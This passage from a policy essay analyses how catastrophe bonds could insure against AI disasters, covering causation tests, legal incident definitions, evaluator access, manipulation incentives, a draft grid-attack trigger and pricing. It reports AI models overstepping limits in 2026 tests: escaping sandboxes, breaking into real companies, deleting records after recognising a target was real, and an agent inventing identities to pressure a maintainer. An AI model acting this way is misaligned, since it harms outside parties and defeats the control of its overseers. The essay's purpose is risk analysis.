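Official reports score only "fair" on being pre-agreed because lawmakers can change the definitions during the bond's term. Court damages also score "fair" because nobody yet knows what rules courts will apply to AI.

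Harm is the best trigger on every test except the last, which it fails completely. A workable trigger would therefore probably combine a measurement of harm with a separate finding about its cause. The bond could not pay until both conditions were met, and the finding about cause would almost always take longer.

### When the harm is certain and the cause is not

Before an AI bond can pay out, someone must establish what caused the disaster. Jamaica could receive its money after Hurricane Melissa without anyone establishing why the storm formed. Suppose hackers cut the power to a city for two days in winter, and 60 people die. Within a few weeks, everyone agrees on the number of deaths and the customer-hours of lost power. Investigators then find that the hackers had an AI model write part of their code, that the utility had ignored a security warning, and that cold weather had already strained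 the grid.

Whether AI "caused" these deaths depends on the test in the contract. If AI must be the only cause, the bond will hardly ever pay, because most disasters have several causes. If AI must be a necessary cause, the calculation agent has to work out whether the hackers would have failed without the model, and experts could argue about that for years. Under a third test, the model need only have materially contributed to the harm. California and New York use this wording in their AI safety laws, and it would probably cover the power cut. Applying it still takes judgement, since the hackers might have used the model only to tidy up code that already worked.

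The choice of test also matters when several models are involved, which the reader in AI Frontiers also asked about. Suppose models from two developers attack the same grid on the same night, and either attack alone would have shut it down. Neither developer's bond pays under the necessary-cause test, because the other developer's model would have shut down the grid anyway, but both bonds pay under the contribution test.

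A contract must also state how sure the calculation agent has to be that AI contributed to the disaster. A regulator can reasonably ask for a report on mere suspicion, because a mistaken report does little harm. Investors who stand to lose $200 million would want the agent to find AI's involvement at least more likely than not.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI could contribute to a disaster in three ways. A person might use a model to do harm, a model might make a mistake while doing permitted work, or a model might act against the limits its developer or user set. Each needs different trigger wording and evidence.

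| | How a contract could define the cause | Main evidence | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person got expert-level help from the model that public sources did not offer, and the help materially contributed to the harm | The person's conversations with the model | Whether the person could have managed without it |
| Accident | The model's output or action, during a task it was permitted to do, materially contributed to the harm | Records of what the model did and what its operators approved | How much of the blame belongs to the operators |
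| Loss of control | The model acted outside the permissions it had, or evaded an attempt to stop it, and this materially contributed to the harm | The permissions, and logs of the model's actions | Whether somebody had secretly authorised it |

These categories overlap. The reader in AI Frontiers asked about cases where an AI tricks a human into helping it, a human helps it willingly, or a human sets off a biological weapon that AI helped to obtain. The third case is misuse if the human was in charge and loss of control if the AI was, and investigators might never find out which one was.

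A bond that covers all three causes on the same terms would avoid much of this problem, because the calculation agent would need to decide only whether the model materially contributed. The categories matter when a bond excludes one of them. Investors might prefer to exclude misuse, as some epidemic policies exclude deliberate releases of a pathogen. The agent would then have to establish who was in charge before anyone received money, and the bond would not cover the power cut.

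Users can run older models with public weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) on their own computers, so the developer has no record of their conversations. A bond could cover misuse of such a model in its terms but almost never pay out for it, unless the police recovered the user's computer.

### Paying before a court decides

Reti and Weil suggest a hybrid trigger, in which money would go into escrow after certain technical failures and to victims once a court confirmed liability. A catastrophe bond already holds its collateral in a trust account, so the main effect of the escrow would be to stop investors from taking their money back if the bond matured before the case ended. Victims would still wait as long as they would under a court trigger.

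A different hybrid could pay part of the money as soon as the harm passed a threshold, and the rest after a finding that AI had contributed. Investors would lose some principal in disasters unrelated to AI. In a hypothetical example, harm passes the threshold in 2% of years and AI contributes in a quarter of those cases. Its premiums are based on a risk margin of five times the expected loss, close to the lowest multiple on Beazley's 2025 cyber bond.

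| Trigger | Expected loss per year | Yearly premium per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and AI's contribution | 0.50% | $2.5 million |
| 30% for harm, 70% after a finding on AI's contribution | 0.95% | $4.75 million |
| Harm alone | 2.00% | $10 million |

Paying out 30% early nearly doubles the premium. A government sponsor might accept the higher premium because it needs money for relief whatever caused the disaster. A developer would have little reason to, since most of the early payments would be for accidents it didn't cause.

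### Disaster definitions already in law

A bond could base its event definition on existing law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of New York's RAISE Act, uses the same definitions with a shorter reporting deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

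The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety measures developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The table's EU column comes from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the law firm BCLP.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
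|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights |
| AI's role | Materially contributed, in one of three listed ways | Same as California | Caused the harm, or is reasonably suspected of it |
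| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No individual reports by default |

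Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American thresholds suit a catastrophe bond better. The European definition can apply to harm to a single person, which is far too common for a bond to cover. Its infrastructure rule, however, may be too strict, because BCLP describes the disruption it covers as "serious and irreversible". Engineers can usually restore power within days, so even a very costly power cut might not count. The law firm Latham & Watkins also says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. That is tolerable in a reporting duty but would be a serious fault in a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

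A bond could not simply copy the American definitions either, because not all critical safety incidents are catastrophes. A single injury can be one if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone. The contract would have to refer only to incidents above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

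The definition also leaves a gap because it lists only three ways AI can contribute: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user. The first is misuse, the third is loss of control, and the second could be either. An ordinary accident may fit none of them. If an AI system running a utility's grid sent a wrong command and 60 people died, the system would not have committed a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. The hackers in the earlier example might also fall outside the definition if they supervised the model at every step.

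The laws also define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so after an entirely new kind of disaster, investors could argue that nobody had foreseen it. The bond should therefore keep the threshold but drop those words. It should also state which losses count as property damage. The laws exclude falls in share prices and include intangible property, but they do not settle whether a factory idled by a power cut has lost property.

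Finally, both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to this definition every year, starting by January 2027. A bond should therefore specify which version of the law applies, so that a later amendment does not change what investors have agreed to cover.

### The developer holds the evidence

The deadlines in these laws run from the time the developer learns of an incident. Suppose an attack happens on 1 March, and the developer first connects it with its model on 1 June. Its report would be due on 4 June in New York, 95 days after the attack, and on 16 June in California, 107 days after the attack. A shorter deadline would reduce these delays very little.

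Neither California nor New York would then publish the report, and both exempt individual reports from their public records laws, although officials can share them with other parts of government. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymous and will combine incidents, so investors could not use it to tell whether a particular bond should have paid.

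A contract could get around the secrecy by requiring the sponsor to send the calculation agent a copy of every report it files, since the exemptions limit what the public can demand from the state but do not stop a developer from sharing its own report. But a report gives only the developer's account. State officials must review it, but neither law requires them to announce whether the event met the definition. New York's law also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law dropped an earlier plan for third-party audits, which might have provided an independent check.

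Whether a developer wants to disclose an incident depends on how much it has to lose. Suppose its bond would pay it $200 million if it reported that its model had contributed to a disaster. Reporting would also raise the chance that a court discovers the model's role and holds the developer liable for all the damage from 20% to 60%. The developer's expected liability would then rise by 40% of the damage, which is more than the bond pays if the damage exceeds $500 million.

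| Total damage | Expected liability if silent | Expected liability if it reports | Payout if it reports | Net effect of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $60 million | $180 million | $200 million | Gains $80 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1.2 billion | $240 million | $720 million | $200 million | Loses $280 million |

The developer has a reason to exaggerate its model's part in the smaller disaster and to hide it in the larger one, the kind the bond is meant to cover. The fine for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. A fine of this size would give the developer enough reason to report in the $500 million case but would not change the outcome in the other two.

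If a developer withholds information, other people may reveal it. Both states accept reports from members of the public. California also protects employees who assess these risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A victim's computers may also hold traces of the attack. These sources make concealment riskier, but they are unlikely to give a calculation agent a complete record within weeks.

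A contract also has to specify what happens if the developer's logs are missing. A developer could delete its logs to get the payout if missing logs count as proof that AI contributed, or to protect itself from a lawsuit if they count as proof that AI did not. The penalty for missing logs should therefore fall on the developer rather than on investors. The contract could require a developer that fails to keep the records to pay victims the full amount of the bond from its own funds, although this works only if the developer has the money.

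### Outside evaluators as calculation agents

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have been working inside two leading developers, where they might see this evidence directly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees now use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

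An evaluator with this access could read a model's logs days after an incident, while outsiders would still be asking the developer for them. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. A calculation agent for an AI bond would need similar access and understanding.

The access OpenAI gives outside assessors is too short and narrow for a bond's agent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six people. A typical bond lasts three years, and its agent would need access throughout that time and during any investigation afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,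 praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Limited access can also prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Unlike a research group, a calculation agent cannot stop at an inconclusive result, because the money must go either to the victims or back to investors. If an inconclusive result meant no payout, a developer that feared a finding against it could prevent the payout by restricting the agent's access.

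Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The bond contract could address the objection about authority by giving the agent a right of access that the developer could not withdraw. The social ties would be harder to remove. Investors and victims might each insist on approving the agent, as parties to an arbitration do.

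Another conflict would arise if the same evaluator also rated the developer's safety. Reti and Weil name METR and Apollo among the organisations whose work could feed the index that sets a developer's coupon. An evaluator that had given a model a good rating would embarrass itself by finding that the model had helped to cause a disaster. AIR Worldwide was both modeller and calculation agent for the pandemic bond, but it had no control over how WHO counted deaths, whereas an AI evaluator would interpret logs that hardly anyone else could see. The safety rater and the calculation agent should therefore be different organisations. The calculation agent would also need help from specialists, since people who test AI models are not usually experts on power grids or epidemics.

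### What redaction would do to a trigger

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes. OpenAI's terms with its assessors also include disclosure periods before publication. The companies have good reasons for these restrictions, since a full account of how a model broke into a power company could help the next attacker. Anthropic also mentions commercially sensitive details about computing power and training.

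If the company can redact only the supporting evidence, the bond can still pay, but investors must trust the agent's account of why they lost their money. The pandemic bond's growth test had a milder version of this fault, because outsiders could see the case counts. If the company can remove or delay the finding itself, then as sponsor it has a veto over its own trigger, which few investors or victims would accept.

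The contract could separate the finding from the evidence. The agent would issue a short certificate stating whether each condition held, and the sponsor would have no right to edit or delay it. A second expert, bound by confidentiality, would check the certificate against the complete record. The certificate could also state whether the public version leaves out anything that matters. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Apollo Research has secured a related right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

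These safeguards would make the trigger verifiable, but only by a few people, so investors would probably ask for a higher margin than for a trigger they could check themselves.

### Who could profit from setting off the trigger

People can cause an AI disaster deliberately or make an ordinary disaster look like the work of AI, whereas nobody can steer a hurricane into the boxes that trigger Jamaica's bond. An attacker who wanted to hurt a particular developer could use its model for a small part of an attack and leave the evidence where investigators would find it. Under a material-contribution test, the agent would have to decide whether the model's help was material. Excluding deliberate attacks would remove this opportunity, but it would also remove all coverage for misuse.

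Sponsors can also influence a trigger in subtler ways. Madhav and colleagues describe how a government close to a payout might relax its disease controls, or take only half-measures, knowing that it will be paid if they fail. They think this danger grows as the trigger gets closer. A developer whose model was causing a long outage could likewise be slow to shut it down.

The shape of the payout affects how tempted the sponsor is to delay restoring service. Suppose a $200 million bond pays in full once an outage reaches 100 million customer-hours. At 99 million, the next million customer-hours are worth $200 million to the sponsor. If the bond instead pays in proportion between 50 million and 150 million customer-hours, each additional million is worth $2 million. The sponsor still gains from delay, but much less than it would probably lose from lawsuits and departing customers.

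Madhav and colleagues also point out that the prospect of a payout can lead a country to look harder for cases, which is good for the public but bad for investors, because it makes a payout more likely than the modellers assumed. A technical trigger could have the same effect, since a developer expecting a payout might improve its monitoring and detect more break-ins. If the payout went to victims instead, the developer might monitor less to keep its record clean. A trigger based on deaths or outages would depend less on how hard the developer looks.

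Their remedies for unneeded payouts include limiting the money to agreed uses, reimbursing only costs already incurred, and asking for proof of loss. Each would reduce a sponsor's gain from manipulation but would also make a parametric bond more complicated and more like an indemnity bond, with more to audit after the disaster. Paying victims directly would also help, although the developer would still benefit to the extent that the payments reduced what it owed in court.

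Traders could profit too, if they bought a separate contract that paid out on the same trigger. Someone who stood to gain $20 million from an AI disaster would have a motive to cause one, or to spread false evidence that AI had caused a disaster that had already happened. Share trading already offers the same opportunity on a larger scale. A 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company is a $5 billion loss, so a criminal who could cause an AI disaster would have little need for a $200 million bond to profit from it.

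Reti and Weil suggest that investors hedge by betting against technology shares, but this could also let a bondholder profit from a disaster. An investor who loses $10 million on the bond after an AI disaster but earns $15 million on the bet gains $5 million overall. Most such investors would at worst hope for a disaster, not try to cause one, but they would be poor monitors of the developer's safety.

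Trading on early information is probably the more realistic problem. Employees and embedded evaluators could know weeks before investors that a model had contributed to a disaster, and could sell their bonds or tip off a friend. The contract should bar the calculation agent's staff from trading in the bond or the sponsor's shares. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the bond's contract could extend these to cover trading.

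### A standard list or a trigger for each developer

The proposal for AI risk bonds has each developer write its own trigger, which would force the developer to explain what it thinks could go wrong. The main argument for this approach is that a fixed list of triggers would soon be out of date.

The argument is strong for technical events. A list from 2023 might have focused on chatbots that give false answers and mostly left out agents that break into companies. Madhav and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in epidemic insurance, where designers tend to build a trigger around the most recent outbreak. An AI trigger drafted in late 2026 could easily give too much weight to that year's break-ins.

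A list of harms is much less likely to go out of date than a list of AI behaviours. Deaths, power cuts and destroyed property will still matter in ten years, whatever new behaviour causes them, and a contract that defines the disaster by these results does not need to predict how the AI will cause it. The list would also need to last only for the term of one bond, typically three years, and could be revised for the next.

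Letting every developer choose its own trigger would also make the bonds hard to compare. Suppose two developers are equally dangerous, each with a 2% yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills more than 50 people and a 0.4% chance of one that kills more than 500. The first sets its trigger at 50 deaths and the second at 500. If investors charge five times the expected loss and lose either all their principal or none of it, the first developer pays a margin of 10% and the second pays 2%. Anyone using the margins to measure safety would wrongly conclude that the second developer was five times safer.

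In principle, auditors could correct for this, since the proposal has them rate the trigger as well as the developer. But they would need a common standard for rating triggers, and that standard would serve much the same purpose as a list. It would be simpler to require every bond to cover the same minimum set of harms and let developers add technical events. California and New York already share a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, which could serve as the minimum once its gap for accidents is closed.

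## A draft AI trigger tested on real and imagined events

The contract below illustrates a trigger for an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. All its thresholds, sums and dates are hypothetical. It covers only electricity, because customer-hours of lost power and days without clean water are different units and would need separate thresholds. The bond raises $200 million for three years. Its sponsor is a victims' fund that several AI developers pay into. The contract counts days from the start of the outage.

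| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Event | All loss of electricity service in the mainland United States within 168 consecutive hours that results from unauthorised interference with a utility's computers, if an AI model materially contributed to the interference |
| First layer | Pays 25% ($50 million) if the outage reaches 50 million customer-hours and the panel finds by day 30 that AI probably contributed |
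| Second layer | Pays the other 75% ($150 million) if the first layer has paid, the panel has not withdrawn its finding, and the industry's insured losses reach $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Storms, earthquakes and equipment faults; faulty software updates; exercises that the utility agreed to; outages that begin during a declared war; attacks ordered by the sponsor or a contributing developer |
| Outage data | Hourly counts of customers without power, which an independent monitor collects from utilities. If a utility stops reporting, its last count stands for up to 12 hours |
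| Loss data | An independent firm's estimate as it stands on day 120. Later revisions do not count |
| Panel | Two grid engineers, two AI investigators and a retired judge, all acceptable to both sponsor and investors. Three votes decide |
| Calculation agent | A separate firm that certifies the customer-hours by day 10 and the loss estimate on day 120 |
| Records | Developers hand over relevant logs within five days of a request. The panel's 30 days stop running while any developer is late |
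| Payment | Within seven days of the last condition, so by day 37 for the first layer and day 127 for the second, unless late logs have stopped the clock |

The draft assumes that utilities would supply hourly counts, that a firm would estimate losses from this kind of attack, and that five qualified people would start work within days. A sponsor would have to arrange all of this before the sale.

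The draft trigger combines a physical measurement with an industry loss index. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a study of cover for German windstorms, calls such bonds hybrids. The draft includes a rule for a utility that stops reporting because Madhav and colleagues advise designers to document in advance how they will fill gaps in the data.

The draft fixes the loss estimate on day 120 to prevent a late revision like the one that wiped out Mariah Re's investors. It excludes declared wars, which causes no delay because their starting dates are known. It doesn't exclude other attacks by foreign states, because finding out who ordered them could take far longer than 30 days. The exclusion for faulty updates rules out accidents like the CrowdStrike outage.

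The simpler trigger used for comparison does not require proof of harm. It pays the whole $200 million once the panel confirms that an AI model has gained unauthorised access to an outside company's systems.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had escaped from a closed test environment and carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials.

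OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations. In each case, a Claude model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

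Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

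Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts seven test runs across the four cases, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google escaped. Meta's Muse Spark entered one company's systems and reportedly made changes there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta promised a report after its investigation (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems and stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known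 breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

In another case, in late July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent invented online identities to press a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. The access trigger would probably not have fired unless its wording counted accounts opened under false names as "access".

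### Was there a loss to pay for?

Any one of the successful break-ins would have cost investors all $200 million under the access trigger. Anthropic's accounts and the news reports on Meta and Google describe copied data, stolen credentials and altered systems, but give no figure for money lost. The victims must have had some costs from investigating the intrusions and repairing the damage, but nothing in the accounts suggests costs anywhere near $200 million, so the payout would almost certainly have been a false positive. The draft trigger would correctly have paid nothing, because nobody lost power.

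A false positive also uses up the cover. If the attack on Hugging Face had exhausted the collateral in July, the victims of a real attack on the grid in September would have received nothing from the bond.

Raising the threshold, for example to 1,000 systems, could exclude Anthropic's cases, since the malicious package ran on only 15. But the number of systems is a poor measure of harm, because compromising one control computer at a utility can do more damage than compromising 1,000 office laptops. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* makes a similar point about failures at AI providers, where an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not match the insured loss.

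The access trigger also depends on somebody noticing the break-in.

| Case | Break-in | Link to an AI model established | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | By 16 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | By late July | 18 September |

Two of Anthropic's first three victims noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. If a bond with the access trigger had matured on 30 June, investors would have got their money back before anyone knew about the break-ins of the previous six months. Anthropic's first search also missed the January case. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A less thorough developer might have found none of the break-ins, and investors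 in its bond would have kept their principal.

A large power cut would bring in investigators at once, whereas nobody was looking for these break-ins at the time, so their delays of two to seven months are a poor guide to whether a panel could meet a 30-day deadline. The Hugging Face attack is a better guide. The company had identified an AI agent by its first announcement, but naming the developer took five more days, which is why the draft doesn't require the panel to say whose model took part. A full explanation came 41 days after the first announcement, when OpenAI and two independent firms published their technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

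Early explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. A panel that had to separate accident from loss of control within 30 days might well have chosen the wrong category. The draft's single test of material contribution avoids this problem because the result is the same under either explanation.

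### Three imagined disasters

The next table shows what each trigger would pay in three imagined disasters. For the outbreak, a threshold of 1,000 confirmed deaths replaces the draft's outage test, and the panel's 30 days start when deaths reach that number.

| Event | Harm | Draft trigger | Access trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the grid with clear AI involvement | 120 million customer-hours and $3 billion of insured losses | $50 million by day 27, $150 million by day 127 | $200 million by day 27 |
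| Slow wave of AI-enabled fraud | $3.6 billion over two years | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI-assisted disease outbreak | 1,000 deaths by day 60, and more later | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first event, attackers use an AI agent to shut down substations, and 4 million customers lose power for 30 hours. The outage passes 50 million customer-hours after 12.5 hours. The utility's records show that the agent sent the commands, and the panel reports on day 20. The access trigger does better here because it pays everything at once, but only if no earlier break-in has used up the money.

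In the second, criminals use AI to imitate voices and write convincing messages, and fraud losses rise by $150 million a month for two years. The total is larger than the insured losses from the grid attack, but there is no outage, and nobody breaks into anything because the victims send the money themselves. *Multi-Trigger Crypto CAT Bonds with On-Chain Settlement* (2026) proposes a trigger that could cover such losses. It was designed for losses on cryptocurrency platforms and fires when either the largest single loss or the running total passes its own threshold. If the threshold for the running total were $2 billion, the bond would pay in the 14th month.

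Fraud existed before AI, so the contract would have to count only the losses above a normal level. Madhav and colleagues describe a similar rule for meningitis, a fairly routine disease, where an event can begin once cases rise far enough above their historical baseline. Suppose normal fraud is $1 billion a month and losses rise to $1.15 billion. If the estimating firm sets the baseline 10% too low, it measures an excess of $250 million a month instead of $150 million, and the bond pays in the eighth month. If it sets the baseline 10% too high, the measured excess is $50 million a month, which adds up to $1.2 billion in two years, and the bond pays nothing. Even an accurate baseline would not show how much of the increase came from AI.

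The third event is an outbreak of an engineered virus. Deaths reach 1,000 on day 60, so the panel has until day 90. On day 240, investigators establish that the person who made the virus had expert-level help from an AI model. The finding is 150 days too late for the draft trigger, and the access trigger does not apply because nobody broke into a computer system. With a one-year deadline, the first layer could pay by day 247. The money would help bereaved families but do little to slow the outbreak. Even the World Bank's pandemic bond, which did not test what caused an outbreak, did not pay for COVID-19 until May 2020.

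The better solution for outbreaks is to take AI out of the contract. A bond that pays on deaths alone could release its money while investigators were still looking for the source. Some epidemic contracts exclude deliberate releases or engineered pathogens, so the sponsor would have to make sure that the bond covered them.

### How many disasters the panel would miss

Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of an AI-driven attack that passes the outage threshold, and that the panel has a 60% chance of finding AI's involvement in time. The yearly chance of a justified payout is then:

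3% × 60% = 1.8%

The bond does not pay for the other 40% of these attacks, which have a 1.2% chance of happening each year, even though it was written to cover them. Over three years, the chance of at least one attack, paid or unpaid, is 8.7%, and the chance of at least one justified payout is 5.3%.

Nobody can check the 3% against experience. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on modelling the costs of AI services, modellers have to use similar events, such as cloud outages and failures in the software supply chain. The 60% is also an assumption, and the 2026 cases suggest that it depends heavily on how good the victim's records are. Hugging Face, for example, had more than 17,000 recorded attack events to analyse.

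Three more assumptions make it possible to price the first layer. Half of the AI-driven attacks cause insured losses of at least $2 billion, whether or not the panel finds that AI was involved. Attacks that large without AI have a 2% chance of occurring each year, and the panel wrongly blames AI for one in ten of them. It always corrects these mistakes before day 120, so they never reach the second layer.

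Out of 100 AI-driven attacks, the bond would then pay nothing for 40, $50 million each for 30 and the full $200 million each for the other 30. The table compares the draft with two alternatives, using a risk margin of five times the expected loss. The bond still pays nothing under the $2 billion test unless the panel makes its finding by day 30.

| Design | First money by | AI-driven attacks that pay nothing | Yearly chance of paying for an attack without AI | Yearly premium |
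|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything waits for the loss estimate | Day 127 | 70% | 0% | $9 million |
| The draft: 25% after the panel's finding | Day 37 | 40% | 0.2% | $11.75 million |
| 25% for a large outage from any cyberattack | Day 17 | 0% | 2% | $19.25 million |

The first layer makes $50 million available 90 days sooner and adds $2.75 million to the yearly premium. Of that, $0.5 million pays for the panel's mistakes and $2.25 million buys cover for AI-driven attacks that cause less than $2 billion of insured losses. A payout for such an attack is hardly a false positive if a city has been without power for two days. If the panel wrongly blamed AI three times in ten instead of one time in ten, its mistakes would cost $1.5 million a year.

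Dropping the panel from the first layer would save another 20 days and give every AI-driven attack at least a partial payout, but two in five first-layer payouts would then be for attacks that didn't involve AI. This design would cost an extra $7.5 million a year and would suit a government sponsor better than a group of developers.

A cheaper improvement would be to keep the 30-day deadline for the first layer but give the panel up to a year to release any money not released by then. If the longer period raised the panel's success rate from 60% to 85%, the share of disasters with no payout would fall from 40% to 15%. Investors would bear more risk and might have to leave their collateral in place for up to a year after maturity, so the premium would rise. Victims in the late cases would be paid, but they would wait much longer than 37 days.

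### Which AI disasters suit a parametric trigger

The same three questions sort other kinds of AI disaster. The answers are rough judgements.

| Kind of disaster | Clear date? | Harm measurable within days or weeks? | AI's role clear within a month? | Most suitable cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack that cuts power or cloud service | Yes | Yes | Often | Parametric bond with a panel |
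| Error by an AI system that runs infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Usually | Parametric bond with a panel |
| Break-in without an outage | Often hidden | No | Sometimes | Cyber insurance |
| AI-enabled fraud | No | No | Rarely | Indemnity cover for a year's total losses |
| Bad medical advice to many patients | No | No | Rarely | Liability insurance |
| AI-assisted disease outbreak | Roughly | Yes | Rarely | Pandemic bond with no test of cause |

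Errors by an AI system that runs infrastructure may suit a parametric trigger even better than attacks do, because a utility knows which software was controlling its grid and has good reason to keep the logs, while an attacker tries to hide the tools used. The draft covers only events involving unauthorised interference, so a sponsor that wanted to cover these accidents would need to add them to the event definition.

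Indemnity cover would handle fraud better than a parametric bond because insurers could count their claims, and a yearly total would remove the need for a starting date. Such cover would work only for insured losses, and many victims of fraud have no insurance. The insurer would also have to cover fraud whether or not AI was involved, or it would face the same argument over whether AI caused the loss with every claim.

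AI Frontiers introduces its proposal with two imagined disasters. The draft trigger works best for the first, in which an AI orchestrates a cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. In the second, an AI breaches security systems, steals sensitive information and installs ransomware. A parametric bond could cover the ransomware if it shut down a service whose downtime was already being measured. An ordinary cyber policy would have to cover the theft, because stolen data can do harm for years without producing a number that a calculation agent could check.

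## What an AI bond would cost and how much harm it could cover

Even a well-designed trigger does little good if the cover is too expensive or too small. In their AI Frontiers proposal, Reti and Weil estimate the price of cover and the size of a first market in AI catastrophe bonds.

### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their principal a year. They put past multiples at roughly 2 to 5 and choose 4 to 6 for AI, because investors charge more for new and poorly modelled risks. They then calculate what a developer would pay:

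yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of principal

In one proposal, five developers, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, would each pay about $10 million a year. If the total of $50 million is 10% to 14% of the bond's principal, the principal would be about $350 million to $500 million.

The market instead calculates the multiple by dividing the risk margin by the expected loss. The margin therefore already includes the expected loss, and multiples of 4 to 6 give margins of 8% to 12%. Reti and Weil's margins correspond to market multiples of 5 to 7, which is within the range Beazley paid on its 2025 cyber bond.

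| Method | Risk margin | Cover for $50 million a year | Average payout per year | Price per dollar of average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil, 2% plus 4 times 2% | 10% | $500 million | $10 million | $5 |
| Reti and Weil, 2% plus 6 times 2% | 14% | $357 million | $7.1 million | $7 |
| Market method, multiple of 4 | 8% | $625 million | $12.5 million | $4 |
| Market method, multiple of 6 | 12% | $417 million | $8.3 million | $6 |

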